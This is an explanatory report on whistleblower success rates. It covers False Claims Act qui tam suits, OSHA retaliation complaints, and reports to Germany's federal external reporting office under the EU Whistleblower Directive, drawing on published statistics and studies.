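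Engstrom tried to measure the effect of the Justice Department's backing but did not get a reliable estimate. One version of his analysis suggested a large effect, but it also implied that the department was choosing suits worth less than average. He considered this so unlikely that he distrusted the result.

Timing may also contribute to the gap. Lawyers for relators complained to Engstrom's interviewees that the department often joins a suit just before it settles. In such cases, the department joins because success is near, so its formal intervention explains very little about why the suit succeeded.

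Even if 90% of declined suits fail, many of them may be true. Imagine 100 suits, of which 60 are true. The Justice Department has enough lawyers to join 28, chooses only true ones, and recovers money in 25. Of the 72 suits it declines, 32 are true, but the relators win only seven because they lack the government's records and staff. The success rates are then about 90% for joined suits and 10% for declined suits, as in Engstrom's data, although 44% of the declined suits are true.

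The real share could be much higher or lower. In some declined suits, the allegations are also factually accurate but the law is uncertain. Engstrom's 2014 study of about 6,000 suits supports the concern that relators' lawyers press unsettled questions of law that public prosecutors would leave alone. The billing clerk might describe her employer's practices correctly and still lose because a judge decides that Medicare's rules allowed them.

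### The record year for declined suits

In fiscal 2025, suits that the Department of Justice had declined to join brought in $2.29 billion of the $5.34 billion in qui tam settlements and judgments, according to the department's *Fraud Statistics*. That was 43% of the total, more than three times the 13% average for 1987 to 2025. Most of the $2.29 billion came from two judgments, so the high share is not strong evidence that the department had been turning away good cases.

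*Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, from the TAF Coalition, a group that supports relators, reports a $1.6 billion judgment against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, and a $290 million judgment against the pharmacy benefit company CVS Caremark.

| Period | Declined suits | All qui tam suits | Declined share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 1987 to 2025 | $7.86 billion | $60.97 billion | 13% |
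| Fiscal 1987 to 2024 | $5.57 billion | $55.63 billion | 10% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $2.29 billion | $5.34 billion | 43% |
| Fiscal 2025 without the two judgments | $0.36 billion | $3.41 billion | 11% |

Without those two judgments, 2025 would have been an ordinary year. The department's figures also include judgments that defendants have not paid. Relators in declined suits received only $44 million that year, about 2% of the reported total, although the law entitles them to at least 25% of what the government collects. If they all received 25% to 30%, the government collected about $150 million to $180 million from their cases.

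The Janssen judgment also shows why dollar totals are a poor measure of how often relators are right. According to Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award* (2026), a jury found Janssen responsible for nearly 160,000 false claims because of how it promoted two HIV drugs. The judge ordered $360 million in triple damages, which implies an actual loss of $120 million, and $1.28 billion in penalties, or about $8,000 per claim. This one successful suit therefore added more to the 2025 total than hundreds of typical settlements would have.

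The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, heard Janssen's appeal on March 18, 2026. Janssen argued that its statements had not affected the government's decision to pay for the drugs. Two of the three judges noted that this was a question for the jury, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Third Circuit Hears Oral Arguments in $1.6 Billion Johnson & Johnson Appeal*. Janssen also argues that the qui tam provisions are unconstitutional, as Drew, Herbert and colleagues explain in *Third Circuit Has Opportunity to Rule on Constitutionality of False Claims Act*. Both the Janssen and CVS Caremark cases were still on appeal when TAF Coalition published its review, in or after the spring of 2026.

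The jury sided with the relators in a suit the government had declined, and a reversal would not necessarily mean that the relators were wrong about the facts. The court could find the penalties excessive or the law unconstitutional without questioning the jury's findings about Janssen's conduct.

Declined suits have also become more important over a longer period. They brought in about a third of qui tam money from fiscal 2021 to 2025, and 60% in fiscal 2022. Because a few large cases can dominate any single year, the success rate of declined suits is better evidence that relators are doing better without the government. That rate rose from 9% to 19% in Mayrell's figures.

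### Who filed the record number of suits

Relators filed 1,297 suits in fiscal 2025, up from 980 in fiscal 2024 and 712 in fiscal 2023. Health care accounts for 57% of all suits since 1987, but only 35% (458) of those filed in fiscal 2025. Another 41 concerned defense, and the remaining 798 fell into neither category.

| Subject of suit | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
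| Health | 348 | 370 | 458 |
| Defense | 40 | 33 | 41 |
| Other | 324 | 577 | 798 |
| Total | 712 | 980 | 1,297 |

The "other" category accounted for about 70% of the increase in suits in fiscal 2025 and 81% of the increase since 2023. TAF Coalition attributes the latest increase "almost entirely" to this category, which is somewhat overstated because health suits also rose by 88 in fiscal 2025.

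The department's statistics do not divide these suits by subject. In *DOJ Announces Highest-Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis suspects that a significant number concern the Paycheck Protection Program, which made loans to small businesses during the pandemic. It also points to officials' encouragement of suits about cybersecurity, unpaid tariffs, and diversity programs.

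Many of the new relators have never worked for the companies they sue. The Justice Department calls them data miners and defines them as people or companies that analyze "publicly available government data for potential signals of fraud", according to DLA Piper's *DOJ launches FOCUS initiative to triage data miners filing qui tam complaints* (2026). Data miners have filed 45% of all qui tam suits since the start of fiscal 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Launches FOCUS Initiative, Seeks Data Miners* (2026). That is nearly 1,400 suits, based on a total that includes the more than 780 suits all relators had filed in fiscal 2026 by about the end of April.

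A data miner might compare a list of loan recipients with business records and find companies that claimed more employees than they had. The method can uncover real fraud, and one person can use it to file many suits. But a mismatch in public data may have an innocent explanation that an employee would know, such as a merger or a clerical error. Data miners' success rates could therefore be higher or lower than insiders'.

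In Engstrom's data, about 16% of the suits came from relators who had filed before. The department was less likely to join these suits, but the ones it joined produced larger recoveries than other joined suits. The data ends in 2011, before the recent growth in data mining, so these findings may not apply to the new filers.

The department responded in April 2026 with a program called Fraud Oversight through Careful Use of Statistics (FOCUS). Lawyers disagree about what it will mean. TAF Coalition describes it as an invitation to file more whistleblower suits, while LexBlog's *DOJ's New FOCUS Initiative Addresses Rising Number of FCA Qui Tam Cases* (2026) describes possible new ways to get weak suits dismissed early. Both could happen if the department encourages careful analysts and rejects careless ones.

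The new suits have had little effect on success rates so far because most are probably still pending. The median suit takes more than three years to resolve, so many of those filed in fiscal 2025 will not appear in the results until 2028 or later. The overall rate may then change substantially even if insiders are right as often as before. Counting data miners' suits separately would show whether the change came from them rather than from insiders.

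### What a settlement establishes

Most successful qui tam suits end in a settlement rather than a verdict, which makes "success" an ambiguous measure. The Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* describes the government's claims as "allegations only", with "no determination of liability", except where it indicates otherwise. A company that settles without admitting liability has agreed to pay, but no court has decided whether it committed fraud.

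Even a company with a good defense may have reason to settle. Suppose the hospital chain thinks it has a 90% chance of winning the clerk's case at trial. The trial would cost it $1.5 million in legal fees whether it wins or loses, and if it loses, it would also owe $30 million. Its expected cost of going to trial is $4.5 million, so it would save money by settling for $2 million. The risk of debarment would make settling still more attractive. A $2 million settlement is realistic, since the median recovery in joined suits was between $1.4 million and $2.6 million in the years that Mayrell and colleagues studied.

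A settlement is still evidence that the relator had a point. That evidence is stronger if the government joined the suit, because its lawyers had usually examined the case and thought it worth pursuing. It is also stronger if the payment was large, because avoiding legal fees is then a less likely explanation. Small settlements in declined suits are the weakest evidence. According to Mayrell, the median recovery in declined suits resolved between 2018 and mid-2020 was well below $500,000, which for a large company may be less than the cost of continuing to defend itself. The median then reached $2.5 million in the first eight months of the Biden administration, but Mayrell and colleagues caution that it can swing widely when only a couple of dozen declined suits settle.

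A settlement may also cover more than the relator alleged. A hospital clerk might report false bills for scans, and investigators might then discover that the hospital was also paying doctors for referrals. If the hospital pays $10 million to resolve both matters, the clerk receives a share of only the part that relates to the scans. The $10 million total would not show whether most of the money came from her report or from what the investigators found.

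Some suits counted as failures still end with money for the relator. If the hospital fired the clerk for speaking up, she could have a personal claim for retaliation as well as her claim on the government's behalf. Engstrom excluded retaliation payments from his count of recoveries, so a suit in which the hospital paid her for losing her job but paid the government nothing would count as a failure.

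A verdict is better evidence than a settlement because a jury has considered both sides and decided what happened, but it may confirm only part of a claim. Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit, CVS Take Aim at Big False Claims Act Judgments* (2025) reports that CVS Health faced a $165 million penalty, which it is contesting, in a case where the jury found no damages. Whether that case counts as a failure or as one of the year's larger successes depends on whether one counts proven losses or penalties.

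## Retaliation complaints to OSHA: few merit findings, many settlements

OSHA investigates retaliation complaints under 25 federal laws, including laws on workplace safety, securities fraud and nuclear power. Between fiscal 2018 and 2023, it found merit in about 1% of the cases it closed, and 24% ended in settlements. A worker can win a retaliation case even if the original report was mistaken, so these outcomes are poor evidence of whether the reports were right.

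### What OSHA decides

OSHA generally looks for the same four elements as in the roofer's case: protected activity, the employer's knowledge of it, an adverse action and a causal link. Suppose a technician at a nuclear plant tells her supervisor that a backup pump has missed two inspections. A week later he moves her to permanent night shifts and writes in an email that he is tired of her complaints. The email is evidence of a causal link, and it would be just as strong if a clerk later found misfiled records showing that both inspections had been done.

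Suppose a colleague reports that the same pump leaks, and inspectors confirm it. The plant lays him off a month later, but its records show that managers had put him on the layoff list before he reported the leak. OSHA would dismiss his retaliation complaint because his report did not cause the layoff.

A worker who is right about both the hazard and the retaliation can also lose by missing the filing deadline. Under the workplace safety law, workers have only 30 days after the retaliation to file, according to Whistleblower Network News, so a roofer who spends six weeks looking for a lawyer may be too late.

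The causal link is easier to prove under some laws than under others. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report fraud at public companies. The law professor Richard Moberly explains in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) that these employees need only show that their report was a "contributing factor", meaning that it affected the employer's decision in any way. The employer then wins only if it has clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report. The nuclear safety law, the Energy Reorganization Act, uses the same test.

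In a typical investigation, OSHA asks the employer for its account, lets the worker reply, interviews witnesses and reviews documents, according to *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers. OSHA sometimes tries to mediate. If it finds merit in a workplace safety case, Labor Department lawyers decide whether to sue the employer. In a Sarbanes-Oxley case, OSHA can order the employer to reinstate the worker with back pay, and either side can then ask for a hearing before a department administrative law judge.

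### Why 1% and 25% are both correct

The table adds up six years of OSHA's published outcomes and shows the most recent of those years separately.

| Outcome | Fiscal 2018 to 2023 | Share | Fiscal 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit finding | 203 | 1.1% | 23 | 0.6% |
| Settlement | 4,570 | 24.0% | 868 | 23.8% |
| Dismissal | 10,808 | 56.9% | 2,154 | 59.0% |
| Withdrawal | 3,097 | 16.3% | 562 | 15.4% |
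| Move to federal court | 325 | 1.7% | 42 | 1.2% |
| All determinations | 19,003 | 100% | 3,649 | 100% |

The success rate of retaliation complaints depends on whether settlements count as successes. OSHA finds merit in 1% of cases, but 25% end in what it calls a "positive outcome for complainant", which covers both merit findings and settlements.

Settlements far outnumber merit findings because a settlement usually ends a case before OSHA reaches a conclusion. Employers that expect to lose have good reason to settle, so merit findings come mainly from the rare cases in which the evidence favored the worker but the two sides could not agree.

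The merit rate has also changed much more than the share of cases with positive outcomes. In fiscal 2016, OSHA found merit in 63 of 3,402 determinations, or 1.9%. By fiscal 2023, the rate had fallen to 0.6%. Over the same period, the share of cases with a positive outcome for the worker fell only from 26% to 24%, so the drop in merit findings by itself doesn't show that complaints became much weaker.

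More recent outcomes are not available. OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* reports that the agency completed 3,245 investigations in fiscal 2025 but does not give their results. In May 2026, the newest figures on OSHA's statistics page were for fiscal 2023.

### What a settlement or withdrawal can hide

OSHA's tables do not include settlement terms. The nuclear plant might return the technician to day shifts and pay her $60,000, while a warehouse might pay a former packer $1,500 because hiring a lawyer would cost more. OSHA would count both settlements as positive outcomes.

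Moberly considered two explanations for the settlements. Employers may settle the strongest complaints before OSHA decides them, which would make OSHA's merit rate misleadingly low. Or employers may pay to avoid legal costs and bad publicity, even when they have done nothing wrong. The settlement amounts would help distinguish these explanations, but he had not obtained them when he published.

The one general description of settlement amounts comes from an audit covering the year to October 2009. Settlements were "generally minimal", according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*. Small settlements are consistent with nuisance payments, but a low-paid worker who quickly found another job would also have little lost pay to recover, even if the retaliation was clear.

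Withdrawals are just as ambiguous. In Moberly's data, 72 people withdrew Sarbanes-Oxley complaints while OSHA was handling them, and 72% of them gave no reason. Another 92 withdrew after their cases reached a judge, but more than half of them said they were pursuing the claim elsewhere, 45 in federal court and five in state court.

Even if every merit finding and dismissal was correct, the share of OSHA's cases that involved retaliation could be anywhere from 1% to 43%. It would be 1% if none of the cases that were settled, withdrawn or moved to court involved retaliation, and 43% if all of them did.

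### Workplace safety, Sarbanes-Oxley and nuclear cases

Workplace safety complaints make up about two-thirds of the total, so they largely determine the overall rates. Sarbanes-Oxley and nuclear complaints had similar merit rates between fiscal 2018 and fiscal 2023.

| Outcome | Workplace safety | Sarbanes-Oxley | Nuclear safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit finding | 105 (0.8%) | 9 (1.1%) | 2 (1.3%) |
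| Settlement | 3,443 (26.6%) | 156 (19.4%) | 43 (27.0%) |
| Dismissal | 6,966 (53.8%) | 466 (58.0%) | 91 (57.2%) |
| Withdrawal | 2,443 (18.9%) | 83 (10.3%) | 17 (10.7%) |
| Move to federal court | 0 | 89 (11.1%) | 6 (3.8%) |
| All determinations | 12,957 | 803 | 159 |

The largest difference is in the share of cases that employees moved to federal court. Sarbanes-Oxley lets them do this if the Labor Department has not reached a final decision within 180 days. An employee with good evidence and a good lawyer may prefer a jury, so OSHA may be losing some of the strongest Sarbanes-Oxley complaints before it can rule on them. Employees with workplace safety complaints don't have this option, because only the department can sue under the workplace safety law.

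There are too few nuclear complaints to conclude much from their merit rate. OSHA found merit in two, about as many as expected if it had found merit in them as often as in all other cases. Both findings came in the first two years, and OSHA found merit in none of the 71 cases it decided between fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2023. The number of new nuclear cases also fell, from 53 in fiscal 2017 to 13 in fiscal 2023. Plants may have been treating their workers better, or workers may have had less faith in OSHA. The decline is weak evidence about the hazards, which nuclear regulators assess separately.

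Whether aviation workers seem to do better than average depends on which rate is used. OSHA found merit in 13 of 484 aviation determinations, or 2.7%, more than twice the overall rate. But only 17% of aviation cases settled, so 19% ended well for the worker, compared with 25% of all cases.

### Why Sarbanes-Oxley complaints failed

Moberly's study is more informative than OSHA's tables because he read the decisions and recorded why employees lost. Earlier studies of employment cases had mostly relied on published opinions, which cover a small and unrepresentative share of disputes, or on government databases with little detail. He used a Freedom of Information Act request to obtain every OSHA decision on Sarbanes-Oxley complaints filed between August 2002 and July 2005, covering 491 employees, and added all the judges' decisions up to June 2006. He coded each decision for more than 100 variables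 with a team of law students and a recent graduate. Two coders who independently read the same 52 OSHA cases agreed on about 96% of the entries.

OSHA ruled for the employee in 13 of the 361 cases it decided, or 3.6%. The judges ruled for the employee in 6 of 93, or 6.5%. These rates leave out settlements and withdrawals, so they are not comparable with the 1.1% in the table above. Of all 491 complaints, OSHA found merit in 2.6%, and another 11.6% settled.

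The table gives the main reasons for decisions in favor of employers. Many decisions gave more than one.

| Reason the employee lost | OSHA | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Filed too late | 18.8% | 33.8% |
| Law did not cover the employer | 15.4% | 28.9% |
| Report was not protected activity | 18.2% | 24.1% |
| No reasonable belief in a violation | 5.6% | 14.5% |
| Employer did not know about the report | 5.9% | 2.4% |
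| Report did not contribute to the adverse action | 35.5% | 21.7% |

Only one of these reasons, the lack of a reasonable belief, comes close to a judgment that the original report was poor. OSHA cited it in 18 of 324 decisions, and even those 18 employees may have been right about the fraud despite having weak grounds for believing it. The table therefore gives very little reason to think that employees who lost had made false reports.

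Many complainants lost on points unrelated to fraud or retaliation. In one case, an employee and employer agreed to explore a settlement, and the employer promised not to object if the complaint arrived after the 90-day limit that then applied. The talks failed, the employee filed late, and a judge dismissed the case despite the agreement. Other judges rejected complaints from employees of public companies' private subsidiaries because they did not think the law covered those employees.

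Moberly concluded that OSHA and the judges interpreted the law too narrowly, and that OSHA also demanded too much proof of causation. When a case turned on causation, employees won 10.7% of the time at OSHA and 55.6% of the time before judges. But the 55.6% appears to be five wins in only nine cases. Those nine had also passed the judges' strict legal screening, so they may have been unusually strong.

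His comparison with aviation is better evidence. Congress modeled Sarbanes-Oxley's procedures on the aviation whistleblower law, and OSHA investigates complaints under both. Yet between fiscal 2003 and fiscal 2005, it ruled for aviation workers in 9.8% of decided cases, nearly three times the Sarbanes-Oxley rate. For nuclear workers, the figure was 2.9%, or 4 of 140. Part of the difference between aviation and Sarbanes-Oxley could still come from the kinds of complaints filed, since it may be easier to tell whether an airline skipped a required repair than whether an accounting choice was fraudulent.

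Moberly also cautioned that his data could not show whether employees had filed good or bad cases. Low success rates are common in employment disputes. In the same period, the federal agency that handles discrimination complaints found for employees in between 5% and 14% of the cases it decided, depending on the type of discrimination.

Employees did no better in later years. By June 2010, the Labor Department had upheld 25 Sarbanes-Oxley claims and rejected 1,066, a success rate of 2.3%, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2010). The rate was 1.9% in OSHA's figures for fiscal 2018 to 2023, counting only merit findings and dismissals. Calculated the same way, the rate was 2.2% for nuclear workers and 3.8% for aviation workers, both lower than in the period Moberly studied.

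### What happens on appeal

A Sarbanes-Oxley case can continue after OSHA dismisses it. A Labor Department judge can consider the complaint afresh, and the losing side can then appeal to the department's Administrative Review Board and then to a federal appeals court.

Fewer than half of the 230 outcomes that Moberly recorded for cases before judges were rulings. Employers won 87 cases and employees won 6. Another 42 cases settled, seven times as many as employees won. Employees withdrew 92 cases, and 3 went to arbitration. Among the cases Moberly could trace to a judge after OSHA had decided for the employer, about 17% settled. OSHA's tables would count these as dismissals, even though the employees eventually got something.

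Employers were more willing to settle at this stage than during OSHA's investigation, so the settlements may reflect the cost of a hearing more than the strength of the evidence. The judges' decisions are not much better evidence of whether retaliation occurred. Judges held factual hearings in only 26 of the 93 cases they decided, and more than 95% of their rulings for employers relied at least partly on a deadline or on the law's coverage.

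An appeal can also undo a win. In an early case against the brokerage Southwest Securities, an employee who had no lawyer filed her complaint two days late. OSHA and a judge excused the delay because she had already tried to complain to other agencies. She won before the judge, but the review board later overturned the decision for a reason unrelated to the late filing.

### Complaints that never become cases

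All the rates so far leave out most people who contact OSHA. The agency received 14,125 retaliation complaints in fiscal 2025 and docketed 3,352, or 24%. Docketing a complaint means formally opening a case and telling both sides that OSHA will investigate. If docketed complaints ended as they did between fiscal 2018 and fiscal 2023, about one in 400 of all complaints would lead to a merit finding, and about 6% would end well for the worker. These estimates are rough because they combine data from different years.

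The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2020) reports that OSHA received 4,101 retaliation complaints from February to May 2020. By the end of May, OSHA had closed 2,220 (54%) at screening, sent 568 (14%) to states that run their own safety programs, and docketed 1,133 (28%) for investigation. The remaining 180 were still pending. Investigators took an average of 10 days to close a complaint at screening.

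Screeners check whether one of the laws covers the complaint, whether the worker filed on time, and whether the allegations would amount to retaliation if true. A complaint could fail any of these checks even if the worker had conclusive evidence for the allegations. Complaints that go to the states have not failed these checks. State programs run their own retaliation investigations and completed 1,279 of them in fiscal 2025.

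Some complaints that fail screening still appear in the outcome tables. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Continue to Strengthen Its Whistleblower Protection Programs* (2015) explains that workers could refuse to let OSHA close a complaint at this stage and insist on a full investigation. But OSHA often opened and dismissed these cases at the same time. That would increase the number of dismissals without increasing the number of investigations.

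Figures from a program's early months need particular care because many cases may still be open. The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights advocacy group, found that OSHA had resolved 2% of the COVID-19 retaliation complaints that workers filed between April and early August 2020. That percentage measures how quickly OSHA resolved complaints, not how many had merit. OSHA had docketed 348 of the 1,744 complaints and had not finished most of those investigations.

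The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to file one with the wrong agency. OSHA recently changed its online form to redirect people whose complaints belong elsewhere, and it expects about 3% fewer complaints in fiscal 2026 as a result. The share it dockets should therefore rise, even if workers' complaints are no stronger.

### Whether the investigations were adequate

A low merit rate is weaker evidence that workers' claims are unfounded if OSHA often fails to investigate properly. In 2010, the Labor Department's inspector general examined investigations from the year to October 2009 under the workplace safety, Sarbanes-Oxley and trucking laws. About 80% missed at least one of eight steps the auditors considered essential. OSHA found merit in 2% of that year's cases, while 21% settled and 77% were dismissed or withdrawn. PEER, an advocacy group for public employees who work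 on environmental issues, put the number of investigations at more than 1,200.

The essential steps of an investigation included interviewing the worker and witnesses, visiting the site, and letting the worker respond to the employer's account, according to Whistleblower Network News. The Center for Public Integrity reported that investigators had worked entirely by telephone or email in 46% of the cases reviewed.

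Some of these omissions matter more than others. OSHA could skip a closing meeting with the technician at the nuclear plant and still reach the right decision, but if it never spoke to the colleague who received her supervisor's email, it might miss the best evidence of a causal link. So the 80% figure doesn't measure how often OSHA decided wrongly. But because the worker has to establish the causal link, missing evidence will more often lead to a wrongful dismissal than to a wrongful merit finding. The program's sensitivity was therefore probably low.

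The failure rate seemed to have fallen sharply by the inspector general's next audit. In a random sample of 132 complaints from October 2012 to March 2014, the auditors found that 24, or 18%, were missing at least one essential step.

Some of that improvement probably comes from a change in what the auditors counted. They now checked seven steps instead of eight, and many of the sampled complaints had ended so early that few steps applied. OSHA needed to contact the employer in only 60 of the 132 complaints, and witnesses in only 33. Investigators failed to identify or contact witnesses in 21% of those 33 cases. OSHA agreed with the auditors' recommendations but did not fully accept their estimate of incomplete investigations.

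The 2015 audit also found that OSHA often failed to promptly pass workers' original allegations about hazards and other violations to its own inspectors or to the agencies responsible. When that happens, a true allegation may go unconfirmed because nobody with the power to check it has heard about it.

The average investigation had meanwhile lengthened from 150 days in the 2010 audit to 238 in the 2015 audit and 279 by early 2020, although the laws set limits of 30, 60 or 90 days. Over that time, witnesses move away and forget, and a worker without a salary may accept a small settlement or give up. Investigators told the auditors in 2020 that they could handle about 20 open cases at once, but some had as many as 45.

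OSHA has since reduced its backlog. In fiscal 2025, it sent special teams to work on the oldest cases, and the average age of an open case fell from 187 days to 151. These figures are not comparable with the 279 days in 2020, which was how long investigations took from start to finish. OSHA's announcement did not include outcomes, so it's unclear whether faster investigations led to more merit findings, settlements or dismissals.

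### Fewer staff and a plan to divide the work

OSHA's whistleblower program shrank from 145 full-time staff in fiscal 2023 to 114 in fiscal 2026. In its fiscal 2027 budget request, the Trump administration proposed moving 38 of those positions to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. That office would take over 24 of the program's 25 laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley and the aviation and nuclear laws, leaving OSHA with only workplace safety complaints.

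OSHA argued that enforcing the other 24 laws, which account for about 30% of complaints, had slowed its workplace safety investigations. But the plan would leave OSHA with 67% of its staff to handle about 70% of the complaints, so the average workload would hardly change, and any gain in speed would have to come from specialization.

The new office would also handle discrimination complaints from the department's own employees and enforce some rules for federal contractors. Richard Miller, a former labor policy director for House Democrats, predicted in Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026) that the whistleblower cases sent there "are going to rot". Hema Steele, a lawyer at Conn Maciel Carey, saw possible efficiencies but pointed out that workers often file under both the workplace safety law and another law. A trucker fired after reporting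 bad brakes could then have two offices investigating the dismissal, and they might reach different conclusions.

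## External reports under the EU Whistleblower Directive

Each of the American programs described so far has one agency or department in charge, but the EU's Whistleblower Directive requires every member state to choose its own authorities to receive reports. These authorities differ greatly in what they may investigate and what they count, so there is no substantiation rate for the EU as a whole. The best evidence on what happens to these reports comes from Germany, where the federal reporting office forwarded about 15% of the reports it received in its first 18 months and seldom found out whether they were true.

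### Who receives an external report

An external report goes to a public authority rather than to the employer. Suppose a technician at a German paint factory sees colleagues pouring solvent into a storm drain. The directive encourages her to tell the company first but does not require it, according to *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* by the EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society groups. If she goes to a newspaper, the directive protects her only if earlier reports led to no action or if the danger to the public is imminent.

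The authority that receives a whistleblower's report may have little power to investigate it. The Network of European Integrity and Whistleblowing Authorities (NEIWA) surveyed its members, a few of which are outside the EU, and 28 responded. According to *Results of the Working group on Whistleblower's reports* (2025), 57% of respondents could both receive and investigate reports, 14% could only receive them, and the rest had other roles. Italy's anti-corruption authority investigates reports, while Poland's ombudsman makes a preliminary check and forwards them. Germany's federal office can request information from the employer, third parties and other authorities, but leaves the main investigation to prosecutors and regulators.

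Under the German law that implements the directive, the external reporting office has three months, or six if the case is extensive, to tell the reporter what it has done or plans to do. This deadline applies only to feedback, and a finding can take much longer. A technician who reports solvent dumping might hear on time that her report is going to an environmental regulator, which could then take another year to decide whether the dumping occurred.

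### What member states have to count

In Article 27(2) of the directive, the European Parliament and Council require each member state to send the European Commission three sets of figures a year:

- the number of reports that the competent authorities received;
- the number of investigations and proceedings that began as a result of those reports, and their outcome;
- if ascertained, the estimated financial damage from the reported breaches and the amounts recovered after investigations and proceedings.

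But states have to send these figures only "if they are available at a central level in the Member State concerned", so a country whose ministries and towns each keep their own records could comply without sending any.

In its submission to the Commission, NEIWA (2026) explains that many states send partial data and that the figures are often not comparable. NEIWA wants the directive to require external channels to collect and publish standardized data. Some of its members object that the directive's definition of "follow-up" covers virtually anything an authority does after receiving a report. Some authorities don't have the figures themselves. In the 2025 survey, only nine could give the share of anonymous reports that led to an investigation.

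Even the number of reports received depends on whose reports are counted. The German office's annual report counts reports from anyone, including people complaining about their neighbors. The Commission asks only for reports from people the directive covers, meaning those who learned of the breach through work, according to Externe Meldestelle des Bundes' *Jahresbericht 2024* (2025), so the office has two correct totals for the same year.

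National laws also differ in what they cover. The directive applies to breaches of EU law in listed areas, which do not include workers' health and safety. Countries may cover more, as Germany did. Workplace protection accounted for 19% of the German office's reports in its first 18 months. A country that adopted only the minimum would not have to count such reports.

The Commission published a report on the directive in 2024, but the findings that the European Economic and Social Committee cites concern gaps in national laws, such as missing protection for trainees and suppliers. They do not cover how whistleblowers' reports turned out. Many of the laws were also new when the Commission's report came out. Member states had until December 2021 to adopt them, but most finished in 2023, and Estonia and Poland only in 2024.

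A fuller evaluation was due by December 17, 2025. The Commission held a consultation that August and September and was still working on the evaluation in the spring of 2026. By then, NEIWA had submitted its recommendations, and the EESC had consulted 84 organizations, 67 of them during visits to five countries. The organizations' experiences can help identify where the system fails, but they can't be used to calculate a substantiation rate.

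### The study of Germany's federal office

Germany's federal reporting office opened in July 2023. It handles reports on most subjects, while separate offices at the financial regulator and the competition authority handle reports in their own areas. In *Die Institutionalisierung externen Whistleblowings in Deutschland durch die externe Meldestelle des Bundes* (2025), the criminologist Ralf Kölbel used three kinds of evidence to study the federal office's first 18 months.

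He obtained data on all 2,212 reports that arrived by the end of 2024, as the office had recorded them on February 28, 2025. He also had a sample of 272 reports, which included every seventh one received up to mid-November 2024. Confidentiality rules prevented him from reading the files, so the office's staff coded the sample on forms he designed. He also interviewed seven people, nearly everyone who handled cases. They didn't allow him to quote them, so readers cannot check his interpretation of the interviews.

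| Stage | Reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 2,212 | 100% |
| Punishable if true, on first assessment | about 1,190 | 54% |
| Forwarded | 342 | 15% |
| – to the employer | 44 | 2% |
| – to prosecutors | 108 | 5% |
| – to other authorities | 190 | 9% |
| Prosecutors or another authority known to have investigated | 115 | 5% |
| Known to have led to a penalty | 1 | 0.05% |

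Kölbel also gives the second figure as 63% of the 1,899 reports that the office had classified by then. Whistleblowing Monitor's *Empirical Study Reveals Limited Enforcement Impact for Federal External Whistleblowing Office* overstates the figure by applying the 63% to all 2,212 reports.

For this first assessment, staff mostly relied on the reporter's account, so neither percentage measures how many reports were true. The technician's report would count as potentially punishable because dumping solvent is an offense, even if the liquid later turned out to be water.

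Most of the reports were also about fairly minor matters. Of the 251 sampled reports that staff could assess, they rated only 13 as highly important to people other than the reporter. In the interviews, staff described many cases of repeated breaches of working-time or data protection rules, and said they had received no reports of serious crime so far. In their experience, joke reports, empty reports and obviously false accusations were very rare.

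### How the office judges a report

Staff first check whether the law covers the person and the subject, then decide whether the report is *stichhaltig*, or sound. The law does not define this word. Under the office's own working definition, a report is sound if it gives the responsible authority enough leads and opportunities to investigate. The office can therefore find a report sound without deciding that it is probably true.

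The test is flexible. Staff told Kölbel that they rely partly on experience or gut feeling, and that they are more generous when the matter is serious. They also consider what the receiving authority will accept, so a report that is good enough for one regulator might not be for another.

Staff who handle external reports seldom look beyond what the reporter tells them. They did limited internet searches for about 10% of the sampled reports. Among the 1,180 reports with a recorded follow-up measure, they formally asked an employer for information five times and never asked a third party or another authority. They contact the reporter much more often, usually for more detail, but many reporters never reply.

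The office had recorded a specific reason for closing 718 reports.

| Reason for closing the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Law did not cover the person, the subject or both | 543 | 76% |
| Report was not sound | 122 | 17% |
| Reporter withdrew it | 46 | 6% |
| Other specific reasons | 7 | 1% |

About three-quarters of these reports were therefore closed because the law did not cover them. Even the 122 unsound reports were not necessarily false, since a vague report of real dumping would fail the test.

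The office also closes some reports that pass. If only three people at the paint factory have access to the drain, forwarding the technician's report could identify her even without her name. If she refuses to take that risk or doesn't answer the office's messages, the office will normally forward the report only if the matter is serious or the law requires it. The office closes other sound reports because no authority is responsible for the breaches they describe. It records both kinds under "other reasons", along with many of the reports it forwards, so Kölbel could not count them separately.

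Of the sampled reports that the German office had finished handling, it sent 21% of the anonymous ones and 29% of the named ones to prosecutors or another authority, but the overall relationship between anonymity and outcome was not statistically significant. NEIWA's survey suggests that anonymous reports fail mainly when an authority cannot reply to the whistleblower. The German office addressed this problem in July 2024 by adding an anonymous message channel.

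### What happened after forwarding

Prosecutors opened investigations into 48 of the 108 reports they received and declined to investigate 19. The office didn't know what they had done with the other 41. It had learned the results of 25 investigations, and 22 of them ended for lack of evidence. None of the 25 led to charges or a penalty.

Other authorities investigated 67 of their 190 reports and declined to investigate 13. Whether they investigated the remaining 110 is unknown. Of the 25 investigations with known results, five ended for lack of evidence and 13 for other reasons. One led to a penalty, and six had another result, such as conditions imposed on the company.

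The office knew the outcome of the investigation for only 50 of the 298 reports it sent to prosecutors and other authorities. Some of these authorities, especially tax offices, may not be allowed to share the outcome. Kölbel points out that his data don't show how often authorities confirmed a report or how often a report put an end to a breach.

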